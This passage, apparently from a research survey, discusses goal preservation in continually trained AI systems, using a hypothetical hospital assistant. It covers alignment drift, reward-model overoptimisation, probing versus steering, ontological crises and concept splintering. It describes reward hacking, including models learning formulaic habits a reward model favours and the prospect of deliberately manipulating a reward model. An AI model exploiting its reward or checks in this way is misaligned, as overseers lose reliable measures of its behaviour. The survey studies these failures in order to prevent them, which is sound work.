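In these last three papers, the model learned to be safe or honest through the small update, whereas the hospital wants to teach an already safe model something else. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* warns against confusing these cases, and cites studies in which both LoRA and full fine-tuning made safe models less safe. The training data and how it relates to what the model already represents seem to matter at least as much as the number of weights that change.

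### Measuring alignment drift

Even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measure this loss, which they call alignment drift, with a score named VISAGE. They make random changes of various sizes to a model's weights and record *S*, the percentage of harmful requests that then succeed. In simplified form:

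VISAGE = average of (100 − S)

drift = VISAGE before training − VISAGE after training

Suppose harmful requests succeed 0%, 10% and 50% of the time under three random changes to a model's weights. Subtracting each rate from 100 gives margins of 100, 90 and 50, and the score is their average, 80. If further training raises the success rates to 10%, 30% and 80%, the score falls to 60, a drift of 20. The score measures how easily a model could become unsafe, which a single test of its current answers can't do. This is useful because safety often collapses suddenly once the weights have moved far enough.

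Bach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 ordinary instructions and answers, chosen in different ways from the same collection. The original model scored 78.5, and 2.1% of harmful requests succeeded.

| Examples chosen | VISAGE | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |
| At random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |

The training settings and the number of examples were the same each time, so the choice of data caused the difference. Examples with large gradients often had very short answers, unlike the long answers the chat model usually gives. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best, but scores on the new tasks were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with examples that had medium gradients.

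Another measure is how far a model's activations have moved along a persona direction. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Runjin Chen and colleagues, who found that this movement correlates strongly with how much the model shows the corresponding trait. They also proposed using persona directions to flag suspicious training data before fine-tuning.

However, the readings need a control. On the answers that Drake and Eberstadt used to estimate their direction, LoRA on insecure code moved the chat model towards the persona and full fine-tuning moved it away. On an independent set of answers, both methods moved it away, though full fine-tuning moved it further. A hospital using this measure would learn more by comparing its assistant with a copy trained on records known to be good than by checking whether the number is positive.

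Neither measure is specific to patients. A VISAGE score based on requests for dangerous information could stay the same while the assistant became careless about doses.

### Safety rules in frozen layers

In their survey of continual learning, Chen and colleagues suggest encoding safety constraints in frozen layers and using small adapters to update preferences about helpfulness. They call this modular alignment.

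They argue that developers have to keep updating a model's preferences because what people want from it changes over time and differs between cultures and fields. A newly preferred answer may then violate an older safety rule. This conflict differs from forgetting, because the model may retain both the rule and the preference. Most existing methods address only forgetting. They also train the whole model on a single preference score, which doesn't keep safety and helpfulness apart.

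Nurses at the hospital might start rating the assistant higher when it holds fewer orders. If one score covers both convenience and safety, training on those ratings could teach the assistant to let dangerous orders through. With modular alignment, the adapter could learn to write shorter explanations while the frozen layers still determined which orders to hold.

Chen and colleagues call the design promising but report no test of it in their survey, which covers research up to early 2026. They also found no dedicated benchmark for continual alignment with conflicting norms.

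Drake and Eberstadt's results are a reason for caution, since their adapters made a chat model misbehave even though its own weights were completely frozen. To keep an adapter from affecting its rule, the hospital could run the harm check on a separate frozen copy of the assistant, like the old column of a progressive network, and let that copy block orders even if the adapted copy recommends them. However, the frozen copy would still make its old mistake about the mother and newborn.

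*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* reverses this arrangement by putting safety in a removable adapter on top of a frozen model. The hospital could then correct the mistake by retraining the adapter. But later ordinary training can erase values that a small added update installed. Askin and colleagues removed harmful values this way, and good ones can presumably be erased too. The hospital would therefore have to retest the safety rule each time it trained the assistant on something new.

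## A fixed goal measure under a learner that keeps improving

A goal concept can stay unchanged through further training and still fail to keep a system safe. Suppose the hospital preserves its assistant's concept of harm perfectly while the assistant keeps learning. If the developers train the assistant to score well on that concept, it may learn to exploit the concept's errors. If they don't train it on the concept, its decisions may come to depend on something else.

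### Optimising against an imperfect measure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A reward model is open to this problem because it learns from a limited number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the problem, which they call overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When a system optimises too hard against a reward model, the model's score keeps rising, but the quality it is supposed to measure eventually falls.

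Human judgements were too expensive for this experiment, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and used the large one to measure the true reward.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the system writes *n* answers and submits the one with the highest score. The alternative was reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method had moved from the original system by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the true reward *R*:

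best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh them. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Suppose the hospital assistant drafts *n* orders and submits the best-scoring one, and take α = 1 and β = 0.1 for illustration. The true reward is then d(1 − 0.1d), which has slope 1 − 0.2d. The reward peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10.

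| Drafts (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 10 | 0 |

With these values, the hospital could never write enough drafts to reach the peak. With a worse reward model, say one with β = 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, or about 150 drafts. Reinforcement learning can also move much further from the original system, because each training step starts from where the last one ended.

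Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall in true reward. If each score were the true quality plus independent noise, and both had the same bell-shaped spread, choosing high scores would bring half the improvement the scores indicated, but it would never make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's errors in scoring answers unlike its training examples. For instance, longer answers may be better in every training example, so the reward model scores length highly, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise argues, in statistical terms, that accuracy on the old answers guarantees little once the system produces answers that were rare or absent in the old data.

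A frozen reward model passes the tests for weights, activations and outputs. Problems arise with new cases, which training selects partly because the reward model scores them incorrectly.

In the 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a larger learner didn't make this worse. They compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the amount of optimisation mattered more than the size of the model. But they tested only two sizes, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

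### Overoptimisation in recent work

Developers can't avoid overoptimization by doing without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences.

Overoptimisation still happens in recent models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to counsel patients, using a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward rose throughout training, but the model's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Over the same training, the share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost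 none to about 60%. In a similar experiment on creative writing, almost every story came to include the word "galactic".

In counselling, style accounted for much of the decline. Between the peak and the last part of training, the average score for natural, unformulaic communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a reward model can support. If it learned from *M* comparisons between answers, and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

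√min(K, ln M)

Once the amount of optimisation, *K*, reaches about ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, more optimisation brings no gain and risks overoptimisation. With 10,000 comparisons, ln *M* is 9.2, and doubling the data adds only 0.7. This estimate leaves out a factor for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest reward model, the predicted formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable reward. A formula based on ln *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, while one based on √*M* explained only 80%. The experiments used best-of-*n* and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, so the limit may differ in real training. If the limit holds, a hospital that freezes its reward model limits how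 much useful optimisation it can do, however long it trains.

### Updating the measure during training

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews methods that update the reward along with the system being trained, so that the system can't settle into a fixed judge's blind spots. The counselling study tested one of these. Every five training steps, a second language model looked through a sample of replies for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote a penalty for any new one it found. The reward became

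r = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

With these penalties, the final MindEval score was 3.80 instead of 3.37. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, which could have biased the result, but a different judge also scored the penalised version higher.

This method resembles additive learning because the reward model stays frozen while corrections accumulate separately. The method can correct a habit only after the habit has appeared in the replies.

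Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new comparisons that targeted the bad habits. When they trained the counsellor against the new reward model, its benchmark score again rose and then fell, this time mostly because of different bad habits.

Repeatedly retraining the reward model should still help. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to *k* rounds of reinforcement learning, with a new reward model for each round. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, one round covering a distance of 20 gives a true reward of 20(1 − 0.25 ln 20), or about 5. Four rounds covering a distance of 5 each give about 3 per round, or about 12 in total. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances covered in each round.

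In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small language models. Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds, most of all when each new reward model learned from the comparisons from all rounds so far. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

### A concept that remains readable but unused

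Developers might avoid overoptimisation by never training against the harm concept, but then nothing makes the assistant use the concept. For example, a new column in a progressive network may ignore the old column's features. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that a network's later layers may never use a property that a probe can detect.

Suppose the assistant holds orders that score above 5, and the score used to equal *h*, the activation of its harm unit. After training on home-monitoring records, the score is 0.1*h* + 0.9*g*, where *g* is a new feature that equals *h* on ward orders. A dangerous ward order with *h* = 6 still scores 6, so the assistant holds it. A dangerous home order also has *h* = 6, but its *g* is 0, so it scores 0.6 and goes through. A probe on *h* detects the danger in both orders, so the hospital would find nothing wrong when it checked the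 probe and the ward orders.

In a medical test, a language model missed many hazards that a probe on its activations could detect. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard. The probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, but the model's answers flagged only 45% of the hazards. With a better method of reading the answers, the figure rose to 73%.

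These figures probably overstate the gap. An AUC measures ranking, while the other figures measure detection at one threshold. Also, physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only where a case came from would have an AUC of about 0.83.

Training can create this kind of gap quickly. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their output, but they could still interpret input that used them. The representations behind this ability lasted through orders of magnitude more training.

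The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate, η. The time until the behaviour changed was proportional to 1/η, while the time until the representations decayed was proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French before step 100, and its representations of French deteriorated only after that.

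These experiments trained all the weights. Freezing the old weights would prevent the slow decay, but new parts could still change the behaviour. The hospital's assistant could therefore stop acting on its harm concept long before a probe detected a problem, or without a probe ever detecting one.

### Probing and steering

Developers can look for a concept's influence by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and seeing how the output changes. The probe's own direction can be a poor choice for this, though developers might naturally use it.

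Suppose harmful orders raise the first entry of a two-number activation by 2 on average and the second by 1. The entries also vary for unrelated reasons, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The best probe divides each average difference by the entry's variance, which gives weights of 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.25 = 4. The second entry gets more weight because it is less noisy. Now suppose the assistant's decision depends on the first entry. A push of length 1 in the probe's direction raises that entry by only 0.12. A push of the same length along the average difference, (2, 1), raises it by 0.89.

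Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions ranging from one like this probe's to the average difference. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each push so that all the pushes disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally.

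In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered it best. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the average difference. But the best truthfulness probes changed the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the average difference did. The result was less clear for sentiment, where the best probes steered about as well as the average difference, and a direction between the two steered better than either. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering tests used matching texts.

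The models may still have been using both concepts despite this result. A weak response to steering along the probe's direction is poor evidence of disuse, so the hospital should also steer along the average difference between harmful and harmless orders. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that, in two small language models, the features that produced a probe's score were mostly different from those that drove the model's output, which is another reason not to rely on the probe alone.

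### Testing whether a concept still drives decisions

Activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activations during one run with activations from another, is a more direct test. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) distinguishes patching, which tests whether restoring an activation affects the prediction, from steering, which tests whether changing it can control the output.

The hospital could write pairs of ward orders that differ only in whether the dose is dangerous. It would run the dangerous order with the harm activation from the safe one, and check whether the assistant still holds the order. In the example above, this changes *h* from 6 to 0. The original assistant's score falls from 6 to 0, so it lets the order through. The updated assistant's score falls only to 5.4, so it still holds the order, which shows that the harm concept no longer determines its decision.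 Running this test after every update would reveal the change even though the probe and the answers on ward orders stayed the same.

Developers can also remove a direction from the activations, as Drake and Eberstadt did with a persona direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Elazar and colleagues that removes the directions a probe uses and measures how the model's performance changes.

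Either test needs a comparison with random changes of the same size, because disturbing a network can change its answers for unrelated reasons. Basu and colleagues tried to correct missed hazards in a second medical model by switching off concepts related to the hazard. This corrected 20% of the misses, but switching off random concepts corrected 31%. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a clearer effect with a similar control. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output much more often than removing an equal number of either random features or features that only the probe relied on.

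The average effect can also mislead. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering can work on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, in some cases. The hospital should therefore count how many individual decisions change, especially for rare patients such as newborns.

If nothing changes, the assistant may have the same information elsewhere. When Basu and colleagues set 20 hazard-related features in one layer of Qwen to the levels typical of correctly detected hazards, none of the answers changed. They suggest that later layers compensated. A similar result for the hospital's assistant would suggest that it relies on a concept of harm that nobody has checked, though it wouldn't prove that the assistant ignores harm.

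Letting a frozen copy of the assistant block orders, as suggested earlier, would guarantee the old concept some influence. But if training then rewards the assistant for orders that get through, the assistant will learn to favour orders that the frozen copy wrongly accepts, which brings back overoptimisation.

### Benefits and costs of a fixed measure

A measure that stays fixed is easier to audit, because whatever the pharmacist learns about its mistakes remains true. It also lets the hospital compare versions of the assistant. If the hospital retrained its reward model between January and June, a higher score in June could mean that the assistant had improved or that the new reward model was more lenient. In the counselling study, the researchers could see the decline because they had a fixed benchmark that was not used in training.

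Saved versions are useful for recovery too. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach. Models that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. But restarting discards whatever the system learned in earlier rounds.

The main drawback of a fixed measure is that its early mistakes remain and matter more as the assistant improves. Suppose the assistant is wrong about 10% of orders and the frozen check about 2%, never on the same order. They disagree on 12% of orders, and the check is wrong in a sixth of those cases. If the assistant's error rate then falls to 1%, they disagree on 3% of orders, and the check is wrong in two thirds of them. Always following the check when they disagree would now usually make things worse.

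If the check also supplies the reward, the assistant can learn the check's mistakes. For example, the old concept lets through the order that is dangerous for the newborn, so an assistant that correctly learned to hold that order would lose reward.

People's preferences can also change after developers freeze the measure. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that the usual penalty for moving away from a trusted model limits how far a system can drift, but doesn't repair a reward that is out of date or easy to exploit. It describes giving older preference data less weight as one remedy for outdated rewards.

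The hospital could keep the old check for comparisons, leave it out of training, and update the training reward with new labels from the pharmacist. It could also ask the pharmacist to review every order on which the assistant and the old check disagree. With the improved assistant, that would be 30 of every 1,000 orders, and 20 of those would reveal a mistake in the check. The review wouldn't find mistakes that the assistant and the check share. Their handling of the mother and newborn could be one such mistake, since the assistant started with the same concept of a patient as the check.

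## Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

Both the hospital's assistant and its frozen check treat a mother and her newborn as one patient because they share a record number. The assistant's theory contains the axiom "every record belongs to exactly one patient". Suppose it then learns that this record belongs to two. If it keeps the axiom and adds the discovery, the enlarged theory is contradictory. A contradictory theory implies every statement, including many about patients that the old theory didn't imply, so the extension is not conservative. If the assistant drops the axiom, the new theory no longer contains the old one, so it isn't an extension.

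A conservative extension keeps every old axiom, so if one of them is false, no conservative extension can be true. Much of what a system learns shows that some of its old axioms are false. The developers then have to carry the goal over to a model that replaces the old one.

### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis. An agent's goal may refer to states of its ontology, meaning its model of its surroundings. When a better model replaces the old one, the goal may have no definite meaning in the new model, and the agent can't plan until the goal has one. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, and the agent's new model may not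 include them.

De Blanc rejects defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings. Such a goal would avoid the crisis, because the possible readings stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. But designers care about the world itself, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for it that the agent might manipulate.

He translates the goal instead. A utility function U gives each state of the old model a number for how desirable it is. A map φ then matches each state of the new model to states of the old one. The match can be uncertain, so the translated utility of a new state *s* is an average over the old states *o*:

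(U∘φ)(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) U(o)

If *s* matches an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and one worth 0 with probability 0.3, its utility is 7.

De Blanc chooses φ by comparing how the two models behave. Each model has a finite number of states. For each action *x*, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. With a good φ, either model can stand in for the other. One can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. Translating back requires a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. De Blanc looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

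Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and D is the KL divergence added up over all the states. The first two terms measure how badly the old model imitates the new one, and the last two measure the reverse. (This follows the paper's description in words. Its printed formula has an extra factor in the second and fourth terms that doesn't fit the sizes of the tables.)

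### A corridor with five squares

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. This contradicts its old model, in which three steps right from the left end always reach the right end.

A computer search from random starting points found several possible maps. The table shows the best map from ten runs and its effect on two goals, with probabilities rounded.

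| New square | Matching old square | "Stand at the right end" | "Stand in the third square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal carries over cleanly, and the agent goes to the new right end. De Blanc works out only this goal, but the same map can translate the second one. Its utilities were 0, 0, 1 and 0 in the old model and are 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0 in the new one, so the agent goes to the fourth square.

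That may be a mistake. In the old corridor, the third square was both third from the left and next to the right end, but these are now different squares. Somebody who chose the old square because it was two steps from a door on the left meant the new third square, while somebody who wanted the agent near the right end, but not blocking it, meant the fourth. The utility function is only a list of four numbers, so it doesn't include the reason for the choice. The label "third" can't be used to decide between the squares either, since de Blanc requires that the map not depend on how the states are labeled.

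The agent would also take 0.496 to mean that the third square is worth about half as much as the fourth, not as a sign of doubt. It would therefore be almost indifferent between standing in the third for certain and taking a 50% chance of reaching the fourth. But on either reading of the instruction, one of these squares is worth 1 and the other nothing.

Translating a state into the other model and back gives some warning of the problem. De Blanc observes that this nearly recovers the original state, which is true at the ends of the corridor. But translating the new middle square this way gives the middle square again only 28% of the time, and each of its neighbours about 36% of the time. Developers could treat such a low rate of recovery as a reason to ask what the goal was for.

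De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models that have a finite number of states and share the same actions and sensors, and it takes too much computation for large models.

For the hospital, a more serious problem is that a faithful translation can preserve the old model's mistakes. Suppose the old model tracked only the mother's condition. The new state "mother well, newborn harmed" leads to the same predictions as the old state "patient well", so the best map will probably match the two. The translated goal would then value the new state as highly as the old goal valued "patient well", even though the newborn is harmed.

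Developers could go back to the original instruction instead of translating the old goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes stating a goal as a set of specifications, such as descriptions and images, that the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns. The hospital could describe what it means by a patient, include pictures of newborns, and have the assistant look for a match again after each update. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching, which the developers can notice. A match with the wrong structure would be harder to notice.

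### Concepts that split

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same problem with the definition of death. Before the 20th century, death meant that the heart had stopped. A police AI with this definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths. The definition had worked because a stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Once medicine could separate these, people generally began to define death by the brain. If doctors learn to rebuild brains, the definition will have to change again.

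Franklin and colleagues call this model splintering. It happens when conditions change so much that old definitions no longer work. Their remedy, concept extrapolation, extends a concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They argue that every concept outside mathematics is a collection of features that usually occur together, so any of them could splinter. In one example of the danger, a medical image classifier seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was actually detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them, so it was useless for finding untreated patients.

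Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, has worked out a formal version, which he outlines in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In his account, a model consists of features, the situations it covers, and probabilities that connect the features. A new model refines an old one if every old situation corresponds to at least one new situation and the new predictions are at least as good. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike. A refined model adds the size of the molecules, so a litre of gas at a certain temperature and pressure becomes several situations, such as a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen.

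To compare the two models, one averages the new model's predictions over the differences the old model ignored. If the averages match the old predictions exactly, Armstrong calls the change a pure refinement, which is much like a conservative extension. Usually the averages don't quite match, which means the old model contained errors.

Let *q* be the map that takes each new situation to its old counterpart. A reward R on the old model carries over to a reward R* on the new one if

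R*(s) = R(q(s))

for every new situation *s* that has an old counterpart. The equation puts no limit on the reward in other situations. If several natural choices of R* satisfy it but disagree elsewhere, the reward has splintered.

Suppose the hospital rewards its assistant for each patient it keeps safe, and everyone on the wards has a bed number. The reward could count bed numbers, count people under the hospital's care, or take the average of the two counts. All three gave the same figure every day until the home-monitoring service opened. With 20 people safe on the wards and 5 safe at home, they give 20, 25 and 22.5.

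The definition depends heavily on which choices count as natural. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, pointed out that a value could in principle reverse when the Bitcoin blockchain grows by one block, so every concept might be splintering all the time. Armstrong agreed that this happens, but he would ignore such a reversal unless people's behaviour or stated wishes gave evidence for it. People can usually tell which changes are relevant, but the formalism doesn't include a way to do this.

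The order in which a system learns can also hide a split. Suppose the assistant first meets patients at home when it can recognise patients only by their bed numbers. The only natural reading is then that people at home are not patients. If it later learns the feature "under the hospital's care", the old reading carries over without conflict. But developers who compared the latest model directly with the pharmacist's original labels would find that both readings fit. Armstrong therefore wants systems to look for splits by going back to the original training situations. The same precaution makes sense for anyone who translates a goal in small steps as a predictor grows.

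### Asking people when a concept splits

Armstrong and his colleagues built a test in which smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and other faces have the word "sad". A reward based on these images could refer to the expression or to the text. When the system is given images in which the two disagree, it should produce one candidate reward for the expression and one for the text, and a person can then choose between them.

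The new images determine which candidates are worth considering, even though they don't need labels. In a simpler task, the system has to distinguish a zero above another zero from a one above another one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any curve of either digit would work just as well. If the new images include a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the upper and lower digits, but the system needs different candidates if the images contain digits made of mismatched halves.

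Asking people when the readings disagree makes good use of their time. Suppose 30 of the assistant's next 1,000 orders are for patients at home. The readings "has a bed number" and "is under the hospital's care" give the same result for the other 970, so the pharmacist's answers about those orders couldn't show which reading is right. One answer about a patient at home could settle all 30. That answer could also reveal a mistake that the assistant shares with the frozen check, as long as the correct reading is among the candidates.

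While it waits for an answer, the assistant could hold any order that is harmful on at least one reading. Armstrong suggests a milder form of caution, combining the candidate rewards so that each brings diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms. An outcome that scores 5 on both readings then beats one that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other, although both total 10. He describes this as a placeholder for a better method. Combining the rewards this way doesn't work if the readings are direct opposites, because any gain on one is a loss on the other.

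People may also not have an answer yet. Armstrong notes that the old idea of temperature became two ideas, the quantity physicists measure and the feeling of warmth or cold, and neither is a mistake. The hospital would face a harder case if it asked whether an order for a pregnant woman concerns one patient or two. The pharmacist may know exactly what the drug does to a fetus and still be unable to say what the rule meant, because whoever wrote it never decided. The hospital would then have to choose a meaning rather than work out what it had originally intended.

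Such decisions can turn out well. Armstrong's favourite example is the declaration that "all men are created equal", which eventually led to votes for women, although its writers hadn't intended this. He thinks that no theory shows whether AI systems can extend human values safely, and that researchers can find out only by experiment.

### Keeping old probabilities in proportion

When the assistant discovers new possibilities, it needs probabilities for them as well as values. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a conservative rule for this. For any two old possibilities A and B,

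P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

where P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ is the probability after it.

Suppose a patient's pulse is racing, and the assistant gives infection a probability of 0.6 and bleeding 0.4. It then learns that a drug reaction could also be the cause, and gives this a probability of 0.2. Under reverse Bayesianism, infection falls to 0.48 and bleeding to 0.32, so infection is still one and a half times as probable as bleeding. Ordinary Bayesian learning rules possibilities out rather than adding them. If a test excluded a drug reaction, the probabilities would return to 0.6 and 0.4.

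The rule also preserves many decisions. Suppose the new possibility has probability *p*, and an action had an expected value of V before the discovery and has a value of N if the new possibility is true. Its expected value is now (1 − *p*)V + *p*N, the same form as the output of a mixture of experts after a new expert joins. If two actions have the same N, their ranking doesn't change.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice. Under one of these axioms, people's ranking of lotteries with known prizes stays the same as they become aware of more possibilities, much as Constantin wanted the values of old concepts to stay the same when an agent acquires new ones. In Karni and Vierø's view, a discovery can refute a person's model of the world and still leave it useful as a guide.

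Later versions of the rule allow more correction. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery eliminate some old possibilities as well as add new ones. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) adds a step of ordinary Bayesian learning, and reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which that step changes nothing.

### Counterexamples and replies

A new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, gives an example in which you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You can now rationally consider an affair less likely relative to ordinary friendship, even though you were already aware of both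 possibilities.

The ratio can also change when a discovery only divides old possibilities more finely. In another of their examples, you think that tonight's film at the local cinema may be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. You then realise that the difficulty of the language could vary too. The cinema's owner has simple tastes, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely.

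Steele and Stefánsson consider three defences of the rule. The first is that "they are having an affair" becomes a different statement once you know about the party, so the rule never applied to it. But if every discovery changed the meaning of every old statement, the rule would have no content. The second is that you should have worked out earlier that the film would be easy to follow. But you couldn't have done so before thinking of difficulty as something that varies. The third is that you first notice the possibility and keep the ratios, then learn something and change them. They reply that nothing prompts the second step, since you receive no further evidence.

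A natural repair is to keep the ratio between two old possibilities only when the new one is irrelevant to the choice between them. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that this fails too, though it handles her first example. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 0.5. Then you realise that there may be another tenant. The original rule would keep "Bob" and "a tenant" equally probable, which forces the other tenant's probability to be zero. The repaired rule keeps only the ratio between Bob and the landlord. It allows 0.4 for each of them and 0.2 for the other tenant, so the probability of "a tenant" rises to 0.6.

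Her second example has the same structure. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion, so heads, tails and "lion" each have a probability of 0.5. You then learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, the repaired rule gives 0.4 to heads and 0.4 to the lion, so tails rises to 0.6 even though the coin is fair. The sensible answer is 0.5 for heads, 0.3 for the lion and 0.2 for Stonehenge. Since the starting probabilities and the logical relations are the same in both examples, no rule based only on these can get both right.

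The hospital's assistant could meet either case. Suppose it thinks an alarm is equally likely to come from an equipment fault or from a patient, and the mother is the only patient it knows of on that record. It then learns about the newborn, who has a separate monitor. If it had guessed 0.5 for each source, an alarm from a patient is now more probable, as with the tenants. If it knew from long experience that faults cause half of all alarms on such records, the newborn's share should come out of the mother's, as with the coin. The right answer depends on how the assistant arrived at its original probabilities, which can't be determined from their values alone.

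Mahtani's own explanation is that people already have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor would be only mildly surprised to hear another tenant in the shower, but a close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. She argues that these attitudes help determine how beliefs should change.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that the examples combine two stages. People first revise which possibilities they recognise, then extend their beliefs to the new ones. Rules such as reverse Bayesianism belong to the second stage, and Roussos thinks we need a theory of the first stage before we can state them properly.

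In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that ordinary Bayesianism needs no new rule, because becoming aware of something means being able to make finer distinctions among possibilities. On this kind of view, an agent can assign a probability to "something else" from the start, then divide that probability when it makes a discovery. The assistant could begin with probabilities of 0.5 for infection, 0.3 for bleeding and 0.2 for "another cause", then learn about drug reactions and assign them part of the 0.2. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make good sense of "something else" without already having some grasp of the full range of possibilities.

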